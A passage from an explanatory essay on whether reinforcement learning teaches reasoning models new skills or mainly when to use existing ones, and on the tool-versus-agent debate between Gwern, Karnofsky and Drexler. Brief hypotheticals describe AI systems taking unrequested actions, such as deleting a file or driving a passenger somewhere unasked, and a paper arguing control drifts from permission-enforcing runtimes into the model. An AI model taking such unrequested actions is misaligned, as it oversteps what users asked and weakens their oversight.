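On MATH500, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO for both Qwen models. It scored higher than GRPO on HumanEval for all three models, which is less surprising because the GRPO models hadn't trained on code. Its solutions were also more varied, and its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above GRPO's for every $k$ greater than 1.

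This is good evidence that much of what RL brought out of these models was already in them. It's weaker evidence against RL as developers now use it. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts by itself for well over half of power sampling's gain on MATH500 in each case. The Phi results are also weak evidence about RL in general, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

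The length of the answers matters more. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens per answer, the GRPO-trained version 671, and the base version with power sampling 679. R1-Zero learned to write thousands. So the RL in this comparison had hardly begun to teach the long reasoning that distinguishes reasoning models, and power sampling matched a model that solves problems in a page or less.

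Power sampling also takes a lot of compute to run. With Karan and Du's settings, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as it returns, or about 6,000 for an average MATH500 answer, and it does this again for every question. They estimate that answering a set of questions this way takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over the same questions.

### What the samplers do in practice

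Metropolis-Hastings reaches the target distribution if it runs for long enough, but Talwar and colleagues found that it doesn't get there with realistic amounts of computation. At $\alpha = 4$ it nearly always accepts more probable text and rejects less probable text, so it effectively climbs towards the most probable solution nearby.

They found a similar problem with *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster sampler that develops many partial solutions in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run, its 64 final solutions had only 6 distinct beginnings among them.

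A much simpler method generates 16 solutions at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the 4 that are most probable under the base model and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. The gain seems to come from preferring probable text, and the exact formula matters little.

To check this, they fine-tuned models to imitate the power distribution directly, using RL with the base model's probabilities as the reward and no check on whether answers were correct. Qwen2.5-7B began giving very short responses. Each extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the most probable texts are often too short to contain any reasoning. The existing samplers avoid this problem only because they never reach the power distribution. The method worked well with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which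 already tended to give answers of a suitable length, and raised its GPQA accuracy from 35.9% to 41.0%. On Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC at mathematics.

These results mostly support the elicitation view, because a crude rule can extract about as much as a sophisticated one. They also point to a limit, since probability is a guide to correctness only where the model's tendencies are already good. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) identifies a case where power sampling increases the share of correct solutions but worsens the result of a vote among many samples, because it concentrates the samples on a few dominant answers.

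### The 29 problems that RL had fixed

In September 2026, Du, Tang and colleagues tested this view on individual problems in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the base model. Its average success rate was 24% with one attempt, 78% with 8 and 97% with 32, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

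The success rate on a single attempt shows that the base model could almost solve many of these problems. GSM8K is also one of the easiest math benchmarks, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters is very small by current standards. Even for this model and benchmark, 29 problems is a small sample. If one in ten of the problems that RL fixes were beyond the base model's ability, a sample of 29 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

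Du and colleagues also examined what changed inside a sibling model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on the activity of the original model and all its later versions, so that each feature meant the same thing in every version. The features that RL strengthened most respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the marks around formulas and the start of a new step. The features it weakened respond more to the content of the problem, such as units and the things being counted.

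They then added the strengthened features to the original model, without any RL. The reward in training had required a correct answer inside a set marker, and by that standard accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. When they ignored the marker, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, compared with 30.8% for the RL model. This short training had mostly taught the model to put its answer inside the marker. In one example, the original model correctly works out that the answer is 7 but omits the marker, while the RL model does essentially the same arithmetic and includes it.

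A few worked examples in the prompt can produce much of the gain that RL does. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, while RL without examples reached 76.0%. On MATH500, a harder test, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. The examples therefore produced nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH500.

The study also has evidence against the view that RL only draws out existing skill. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy scored without regard to the marker rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model's arithmetic depends on. Removing them from the RL model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active as the RL model wrote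 but faded in the base model. This is a small piece of evidence that RL taught the model to sustain a computation, which is closer to control than to formatting.

### Problems that the base model can't solve

Every extraction method depends on the base model already being able to produce correct solutions. *Power-SMC* acknowledges that sharpening cannot recover correct solutions to which the base model gives negligible probability. RL changes the model itself, so in principle it can make solutions likely that the base model would never write.

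*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL combines steps the model can already perform into longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. In an invented example, a problem needs 20 steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost never include a solution. If RL on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem on 12% of attempts, and 256 attempts are almost certain to include a solution. The base model could already perform every step but had almost no practical chance of completing them all, so in cases like this the argument over whether RL "adds ability" is partly about what "ability" means.

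RL has trouble learning directly from such problems, since GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt is wrong. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find which problems were barely within a model's reach and which were just beyond it. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these, then ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty. They did this three times with each of five models.

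Training that used a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by half a point, consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found. The result shows that the starting model's limits can move, but not that RL alone can move them, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model moves those limits.

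Better evidence for RL itself comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes experiments that controlled every stage of training. RL produced real gains in pass@128, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within reach. These conditions could explain why many earlier results conflict. Yue and colleagues trained on a fixed set of problems for at most 450 steps, and pass@256 fell. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and more carefully controlled RL enlarged the range of problems that a model could solve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, on a base model about 20 times as large as the largest that Yue and colleagues tested, so Yue and colleagues' results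 may not apply to R1-Zero.

Comparisons between real models are also hard to interpret because a higher benchmark score may reflect peculiarities of how a group trained its model rather than better reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give this warning in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers.

In the training that Yue and colleagues studied, a model writes one answer, receives a reward, and never revises its work in response to what happened. As a remedy, they suggest repeated interaction with an environment, which they think could give models experience that no sampling from the base model would produce. They haven't tested this, but it's close to Gwern's argument that a system which only makes its best guess from fixed data can't improve itself. On this account, elicitation might explain much of what a model gains by thinking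 to itself, but much less of what it gains once it can act.

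## The view that a model which manages its own thinking is still a tool

A sceptic can say that a reasoning model is still a tool, even if it learned through RL to manage its own thinking and answers better as a result. Many washing machines weigh the load and work out how long to run, which makes them better washing machines but not agents. With a reasoning model, a person still asks the question and decides whether to use the answer. On this view, the success of reasoning models shows that tools have improved, whereas the prediction was that agents would replace them.

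### Three meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" can refer to a system that controls its own computation, as when a program decides how long to work on a problem or which part to check again. It can also refer to a system that pursues an objective over many steps, such as a self-driving car that makes thousands of small adjustments to reach an address and takes another road if one is closed. Or it can refer to a system that acts on the world in ways nobody requested, as the car would if it took its passenger to a restaurant the passenger had never mentioned.

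The car is an agent AI, as defined at the start, even if it never does anything unrequested.

Gwern's argument about intelligence depends mainly on control over computation. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* even suggests that an ODE solver, a numerical routine that some neural networks use to repeat a calculation until the result is accurate enough, can be considered a kind of agent. The argument also requires some pursuit of an objective over many steps, because the superset proof assumes that the agent looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. In a reasoning model, all of those steps can be tokens of text.

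None of Gwern's reasons for expecting better answers involves a program doing something its users didn't ask for or want. Even the economic argument only needs actions that people ask for, since passengers want the car to take them to the address they gave.

The sceptic is right that a reasoning model which only returns an answer is not an agent AI, and its success alone can't confirm that tools become agents. This does little to weaken the argument about intelligence, though, because someone could accept that control over computation produces better answers and still call the result a tool.

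### Three systems compared

The table applies the three meanings to a chess program that manages its clock, a reasoning model that answers one question at an effort level the user chose, and the same model when it can call tools while it thinks.

| System | Control over computation | Objective over many steps | Unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, usually through a rule that programmers wrote | Yes, for one game | No |
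| Reasoning model, text only | Yes, learned, within the chosen effort level | Yes, until it answers | No |
| Reasoning model with tools | Yes, learned, including when to call a tool | Yes, across many calls | Only if a call goes beyond what the request implies |

In some ways the chess program is the more agent-like of the first two. If it has three minutes left for its last 30 moves, it has to divide that time among them, and may spend one second recapturing a piece and 20 on a position with several plausible plans. A reasoning model that answers one question at a time has no such budget to divide across questions. Yet Karnofsky counted the chess program Rybka as a tool, because it can display its preferred move and leave the user to play it.

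The user's choice of effort level is another reason to call the text-only model a tool. Gwern notes that the right price for another round of computation depends on the cost of processors and the value of the result to people. A model working on an algebra problem has little information about either. The user knows whether the answer is for a quiz or for the design of a bridge, and supplies some of this information by choosing the level.

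Tool use complicates the last column. If a user asks why a program crashes, the model may run the program to find out. The user didn't ask for that step, but it's a natural part of the request. Deleting a file to stop the crash would go beyond what the request implied. A system can therefore call tools constantly without doing anything its user would regard as unrequested.

### Karnofsky's test

Under Karnofsky's test, a system can remain a tool if programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it. The test is about the program's structure, so a very intelligent system can pass it, and so can one that behaves as though it had an objective. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky allows that someone could fit a utility function, a score that the program seems to maximise, to Google Maps' behaviour.

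A text-only reasoning model passes the test if the test is applied to the final answer, because the user reads that answer and decides what to do. While the model is thinking, however, calculation and action alternate. Each token, such as the "Wait" in the multiplication example, is an action that the system carries out before it calculates the next token. Karnofsky also described a calculation on an existing set of data, whereas a reasoning model adds to its data with every token.

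This doesn't defeat the test, because ordinary tools work similarly. A route planner for a whole country can't examine every route, so it keeps a list of partial routes and extends the most promising ones. Each extension changes the list, which affects what the planner examines next. Karnofsky was concerned with what the program does outside the calculation, and neither the planner nor the text-only model does anything there until it displays a result.

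Programmers wrote the planner's procedure, so they can read which quantity it maximises. The reasoning model still differs in this respect, because RL produced its procedure and nobody can read its objective from the code. That objective may not be the reward, since, as Drexler points out, rewards in RL are signals that guide training, and the trained system need not seek them.

The test is much harder to apply when the model calls tools, because a model that needs a search result to continue its calculation can't leave all execution until the end. Programmers could make it ask permission for each call, but that is slow. If a question takes 40 searches of two seconds each, and a person needs 15 seconds to approve each one, the searches take 80 seconds and the approvals take ten minutes. Programmers could instead allow calls that only read information and require approval for those that change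 something. The test would still be useful, but they would have to apply it to every call. Even a model that only reads does more than Karnofsky's description of a tool allows, because he expected a tool to suggest collecting more data and leave the collecting to people.

The test also assumes that displaying something is not a way of acting, which isn't always true. Gwern reports that in 2019 a researcher described how YouTube had begun to use REINFORCE to recommend videos. According to the researcher, the system improved because it accounted for the later effects of its recommendations, and could lead users "toward a different state". The system only displays a list of videos, but it chooses them partly for their effect on what users do afterwards.

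By contrast, nothing a reader did with R1-Zero's answers could affect its reward. Drexler makes a similar distinction for systems that give advice. A developer can optimise advice to produce a result, which rewards the system for persuading clients to follow it. Or the developer can optimise for the result that would follow if the client took the advice, which gives no reward for persuasion. By this standard, a model trained by RL only to get mathematics right is more purely a tool than a video recommender, even if the recommender produces no chain of thought.

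### Drexler's case for services

Drexler gives an economic reason to expect bounded systems to win. People value AI systems for what they can do, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and buyers care about how good and reliable the service is and how much time, money and effort it takes. Military and economic competition therefore reward better services, and don't in themselves require systems with open-ended goals. In Drexler's picture, which he calls comprehensive AI services, agents are one class of product among many, and even developing new services is a set of services.

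He argues that most practical tasks have a limited scope and an end. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it more intelligent wouldn't change that. Activity unrelated to the task wastes resources, so pressure for efficiency tends to remove it. A model's control over its own computation fits this account, because a service that stops when it has a good answer costs less to run.

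Drexler also argues that RL doesn't have to produce agents. His examples include attention mechanisms in image networks and automated network design. At least three of the studies he cites, by Xu and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Zoph and Le, also appear in Gwern's lists of the benefits of agency. In these cases, the two writers accept the same experiments and disagree only about whether to call the results agency.

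They disagree more about which decisions people will hand over. Drexler expects competition to give AI systems control of tactical decisions, where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time. If a system can make excellent strategic decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and the people in charge will probably prefer to choose among them.

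Deciding whether to write "Wait" is highly tactical. A model may make thousands of such choices in one answer, faster than any user could. Drexler's account therefore easily allows for models that manage their own thinking, so their success is weak evidence for choosing between his forecast and Gwern's.

Another part of his account has held up poorly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post that looks back on it after more than four years, still agrees with much of it but objects that it neglected foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The post's author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. One commenter on the post sees a trend towards a single huge system that acts as a unified entity. This is a serious problem for the idea of many specialised models, but less of one for the idea of bounded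 tasks, since a single general model can answer a million separate questions without pursuing anything beyond each answer. In a later article, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes even "agentic" workflows as a way to organise task-focused behaviour.

*Agenty AGI* (2022), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, disputes the claim that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves. Bayesian Investor invests in many companies, using rules of thumb that tend to reward those that maximise the long-run value of their profits, and makes little effort to predict what each will spend on research. Investors thus already delegate open-ended objectives in a way that Drexler's constraints on AI services would forbid. The post adds that monitoring AI systems will take a lot of resources, so people will be tempted to give them more freedom.

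The analogy is reasonable and supports the economic argument for agents, but it gives no reason to think that a system with open-ended objectives would solve a maths problem better. The post notes that it uses "agent" in a slightly different sense from Gwern's.

### Choosing training examples and acting autonomously

An older objection, from forum discussions of Gwern's argument, accepts that learning systems benefit from making choices but denies that this brings them close to autonomy. A program that picks its own training examples makes a narrow decision inside a process that people designed. A program that only gives advice is far from a fully autonomous one, which is in turn far from one that tries to optimise the whole world. Share-trading programs fall somewhere in between. They trade without a person approving each order, but their owners tightly restrict what they can do.

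The objection fits many of the essay's examples. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports a proposal by Jeff Dean of Google to use learning wherever software now relies on rules of thumb, for instance in compilers and job scheduling. Gwern adds the example of controlling the cooling in data centres. Each change might make computers more efficient, but a data centre that learned to cool itself would not gain any new purposes.

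Gwern replies with the earlier point that only layers separate an algorithm from its environment. A model answering the question about trade between two countries could recheck its arithmetic, run code, search the web, or email a national statistics office and wait for a reply. The email involves another person, which matters for many purposes, but as ways of getting the answer right these are all the same kind of choice, because each uses resources to obtain information. An argument about accuracy therefore gives no reason to limit the model to its own text.

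The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks agency can begin within the calculation itself. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, he imagines software that plans its own search, including which areas to explore first and how best to use its computing resources. He writes that such software may begin to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent". This describes a reasoning model quite well, although Bostrom was mainly concerned with where the search might lead.

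The idea of layers explains why the boundary is blurred, but a blurred boundary can still separate different things. Drexler agrees that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and keeps the distinction anyway. The reply also leaves Gwern's prediction with little content, because if any control over computation counts as agency, the ODE solver and much other existing software are already agents.

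The prediction is a stronger claim if it means that systems which control one layer will tend to gain control of the next, because that also improves their answers. A text-only reasoning model can't confirm this claim, however well it performs. The step from o1 to the tool-using o3 is much better evidence, to the extent that OpenAI took it to get better answers.

### Control inside and outside the model

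*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a way to describe such steps without first deciding what an agent is. Most current agents consist of a trained model and a runtime, an ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and enforces its permissions. Either part can decide when to stop, when to retry and which tool to use. The paper calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body. Gwern also used the word "Cartesian" when he denied that any hard boundary exists, but engineers can build one and move it.

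The paper describes three designs. Bounded services, such as Drexler's, leave nearly all control to people and fixed software. Cartesian agents divide control between the model and the runtime, and integrated agents learn most of the control. The same distinction applies to thinking alone. A program outside the model made s1 continue by inserting "Wait". R1-Zero learned to write "Wait" itself, which moved part of that control into the model, although DeepSeek still set the maximum length.

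RL training alone doesn't determine how control is divided between a model and its runtime, since the runtime can still decide when the model stops and what it may call. But the paper argues that RL on long sequences of tool calls tends to shift control from the runtime to the model. The model learns when to use a tool, when to stop and how to recover from an error, so the runtime's rules for these decisions become less important. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as a single product, so that users see only one agent.

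*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects this drift to continue unless someone deliberately resists it, which is close to Gwern's remark that agents want more agency. The paper relies on design arguments and a comparison with animal brains, and doesn't measure how much control has moved. One reason it gives is that agents with a separate runtime are fragile, because a small change in how the runtime formats a prompt or tool description can change what the model does. If developers can make such agents reliable on long tasks without moving more control into the model, the paper expects the pressure to ease. A model that manages its own thinking inside a program that decides what it may do could then remain a competitive product.

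## Where the gain comes from: experiments that separate quantity, skill and choice

The comparison that Fojo and colleagues made with Graves's network is hard to repeat with a reasoning model. In the same training run, RL makes the model write more, may improve each step of its work, and changes when it checks, restarts and stops. To separate these effects, researchers have given a base model one part of what training changed and measured how much of the gain this produced.

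### The tokens on which two models disagree

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and a version of it that they had trained with GRPO. Both models attempted the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, 16 times each, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. The base model was right on 10.0% of attempts and the RL model on 19.3%. For each change they made to the base model, they calculated the share of this gap that it closed,

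$$R = \frac{a_{\text{changed}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{base}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy on a single attempt.

Power sampling, which favours whole texts that the base model finds probable, brought no clear gain under the same token limit. Its accuracy over the 120 problems works out at 10.9%, against 9.9% for ordinary sampling in the same comparison and 11.7% for always choosing the most probable token. Karan and Du's better results came with much shorter answers. In this experiment the median training attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and at that length the sampler often failed to finish. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

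Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which both models read the same text at every step. If they give the highest probability to the same next token, the base model samples as usual. If their first choices differ, the hybrid uses the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The hybrid solved 18.4% of the problems on a single attempt, closing 90.5% of the gap (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure closed between 86% and 107% of the gap for three pairs of models, one of them from Meta's Llama family.

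One problem shows how a single token can matter. The task is to count the pairs of integers between -100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two simpler ones with 51 and 67 solutions, and the hybrid adds these to get 118. The base model's first choice for the next token is the start of a new section heading, while the RL model's is "Wait". The hybrid writes "Wait" and then checks whether the two sets of solutions overlap. They share the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model wrote most of this check, but without help it failed the problem 16 times out of 16. The hybrid solved it ten times and the RL model 15 times.

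The same substitution can also fail to help. On a problem about a rhombus, the hybrid wrote "Wait" and questioned its assumption that the diagonals lie along the axes. The doubt was justified, but the model kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

The 90.5% is less surprising than it sounds, because the hybrid can't stray very far from what the RL model would have written. Where the two models' first choices differ, the hybrid writes the RL model's, and everywhere else the base model has the same first choice. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a stricter version in which both models always take their most probable token. Their hybrid necessarily matched the RL model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs of models, because under that rule the two produce the same text.

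Akgül and colleagues found that RL changed the model's first choice of token at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model's own ranking. RL therefore rarely made the model write something to which the base model gave a low probability.

### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every response from the hybrid began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this word alone. They also tested whether the later gains come from the RL model's particular choices or only from committing to a likely token at uncertain points. For the second test, they kept the hybrid's rule but used the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed.

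| How the answer was generated | Right on one attempt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

Opening with "Alright" closes a third of the gap, but some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the hybrid's responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant" as the first token, a label left over from the chat format, and almost any sensible word might have been an improvement. Repeated runs of the base model also ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, so a gain of 3.2 points is only modestly larger than the variation between runs.

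Given the same opening, the RL model's later choices add another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain from RL. This part of the gain looks most like agency over computation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple rules could produce it, which would make the model's control unnecessary. One rule forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new section straight after a formula, a place where the RL model often pauses. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.3%, and all 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and does far better, so the number of pauses can't explain its advantage.

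The base model's probabilities contain some information about where to intervene. A classifier that used only those probabilities could locate the positions where the two models differed most, scoring 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only at those positions, accuracy stayed at 9.8%. They conclude that finding the decision points is fairly easy and that RL contributes the decisions made there.

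However, many of those decisions have nothing obvious to do with managing computation. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts. These contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, about 240 per response, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words and the prefix "Re-" made up under 3%, and numbers another 2%. The hybrid therefore borrows both skill from the RL model, as when it replaces a wrong number with a right one, and choices, as when it writes "Wait" to check. A helpful test, which Zhang and colleagues suggest but haven't run, would be to keep only the RL model's reflective tokens, at the positions it picks, and compare the result with a rule that fires equally often.

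The hybrid also bears on the dispute about pass@k. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of problems at least once, while the RL model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the RL model probably isn't. The RL model's choices therefore remain useful in a system that keeps more of the base model's variety, though the hybrid must run both models at every step.

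### Twice as many tokens

Response length is a more serious confound for the argument about intelligence. The base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the hybrid's averaged 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504. Borrowing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the length of the response. The hybrid may do better because it makes better choices, or because those choices keep it working nearly twice as long and any method of keeping it working would have helped.

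Zhang and colleagues report no control for length. The missing comparisons are easiest to see in a table.

| | Base model's usual length | About twice that length |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's own tokens | 10.0% | Not measured |
| RL model's first choice at disagreements | Not measured | 18.4% |

A program could fill the top right cell by making the base model use as many tokens on each problem as the hybrid did, for instance by starting fresh attempts until the tokens run out and taking a vote. It could fill the bottom left cell by stopping the hybrid at the base model's length and making it answer. Quantity would explain the gain if the first change brought accuracy near 18%, and the choices would explain it if the second did. A third comparison would give every problem the hybrid's average length, to test whether varying the length by problem matters. Graves's network had that form of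 control, and the RL model might have it without benefiting from it.

The published figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. In a larger run, the base model solved 10.3% of the problems with one attempt and 20.8% with four attempts and a perfect checker, which implies roughly 15% with two. The RL model solved 19.8% in the same run with one attempt and no checker, using about as many tokens as two attempts by the base model. A second attempt would therefore not have closed the gap, even with a perfect checker. This weakens the quantity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one long attempt might use the extra tokens better than two short ones.

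In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of opening words by searching for short openings that improve a base model's answers. From the 20 most probable openings, they picked the one after which the model's sampled answers to 30 problems agreed with each other most often. This did not require knowing the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the best opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while the RL-trained version of the model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

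The Olmo opening also raised the average response length from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the gain could again have come from length. Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as "Okay" but scored lower than no fixed opening at all, so length alone doesn't help. They also cut all the responses off at the same number of tokens and graded them again. The base model with "Okay" beat the unaided base model at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and reached the RL model's accuracy with about half the token budget.

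The effect of an inserted word also depends on where it appears. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's responses, accuracy rose from 38% to about 70%. When they inserted it at the start of any of the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%. The harm from later insertions fits the failure of the rules that forced "Wait".

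Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about how much of the gain from RL comes from the opening of a response. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the base and RL models differed mostly at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards when continuing the same text. Two fixed tokens recovered most or all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues found that the opening closed only 35% of the gap. Problem difficulty may partly explain the difference, although the opening also helped Wang and colleagues' models on the 2024 AIME. Their RL-trained version of Qwen3-14B also had only 300 training steps on the comparatively easy MATH problems, so it may have had less time to learn anything beyond how to start. If so, short RL mostly teaches a model to begin thinking, and longer RL on harder problems teaches it more about what to do next.

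### Rebuilding a thinking model from its base

Zhang and colleagues' hybrid took both skill and choice from the trained model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to take the skill from the base model and only the choice from the trained one. They call reasoning models "thinking models". Their method has four steps.

1. Collect chains of thought from the thinking model and record its internal activity, averaged over each sentence.
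2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these records to sort the sentences into types, with no list of types given in advance. Between 10 and 20 types were usually enough. Such types include checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal.
3. For each type, find a category vector, a pattern which makes the base model write that type of sentence when a program adds it to the base model's internal activity.
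4. While the base model writes, use the thinking model's activity to detect which type of sentence should come next, and add the corresponding vector.

The base model's parameters never change, so if it couldn't already backtrack, for instance, no vector could make it backtrack usefully. So to the extent that the assembled model catches up with the thinking model, the skills were already in the base model and the thinking model determined when to use them.

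The 2025 version reported that this method closed up to 91% of the gap between base and thinking models while steering only 12% of tokens. That was the best of ten results, and it came from pairing Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a model trained by RL, on MATH-500. The base model scored 63.4%, the assembled model 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. Other pairs did much worse. With Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method closed 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500. Some of the high percentages mean little because the gap was small. An 82% recovery on GSM8K came from a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2.

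*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* became a spotlight paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, in a new version with more models and a more specific conclusion. It covers nine pairs of base and thinking models. Four of the thinking models were trained with RL, four with distillation, and one with both. The assembled models closed about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models but only 11% for the distilled ones. The category vectors also worked much better in the base model when the sentence types came from RL-trained models. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

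The 76% figure is more useful than the 91% because it summarises several models instead of the best case. The paper's account of distillation changed more. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues thought distillation might mainly teach small models when to use various strategies, as RL does, but the added pairs led them to the opposite view.

One experiment in the 2025 version bears directly on whether choosing causes the gain. Besides the category vectors, the researchers used one general vector, learned from random stretches of the thinking model's text, that captures features common to all that text, such as writing in the first person. They then removed parts of the method in turn, using the pair that had reached 91%.

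| Version of the assembled model | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, category vectors applied in random order | 77.8% |
| General vector, random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% |
| Everything | 84.4% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% |

The general vector accounts for 13 of the 21 points. Using the right category at the right time adds about seven more, while using categories at random adds almost nothing. Like the opening word in the experiments above, the general vector gets the model to think without any judgement about when. So in this case good timing is responsible for about a third of the gap, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Even that may be an overestimate, because the thinking model also chose among several steering strengths at each step by picking the token to which it gave the highest probability,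 and this gave it some influence over the content as well as the timing.

### A backtracking signal that only the trained model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined one behaviour, backtracking, in more detail. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which backtracks often. They marked where the distilled model began to backtrack in its chains of thought, then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They subtracted the base model's average activity over the whole text to get a direction, meaning a pattern of activity that is stronger shortly before backtracking.

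Adding this direction to the distilled model's activity as it wrote made the model produce "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model, which the direction was computed from, never made that model backtrack. A direction computed from the distilled model's activity was similar, and it didn't make the base model backtrack either. The direction has no strong connection to the token "Wait", so it doesn't work by simply raising that token's probability.

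One interpretation is that the base model already registers something relevant, perhaps that a line of reasoning is going badly, and that training connected this signal to an action. This could fairly be called learning to control one's computation, which differs from learning to detect errors, something the base model may already do to some degree.

The evidence for this interpretation is thin, however. Ward and colleagues investigated whether the direction represents uncertainty and got no clear result. The direction is active in most of the distilled model's text, including many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so they think it is one of several signals involved. Adding random noise also produced a few more instances of "Wait". They studied one pair of models and call their result an existence proof. Because the distilled model learned by imitation, the experiment shows how a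 model can come to use an existing signal but doesn't show that RL teaches it to.

Unlike Ward and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues found vectors that induce reasoning behaviours in base models, probably because they optimised their vectors to produce the behaviour, whereas Ward and colleagues averaged activity that occurs naturally. Ward and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, the base model on which Venhoff and colleagues' method closed only 3.5% of the gap and for which Wang and colleagues found no effective opening. All three studies suggest that this model had less reasoning to draw out than the Qwen models or Olmo.

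### Learning the choices from checked attempts

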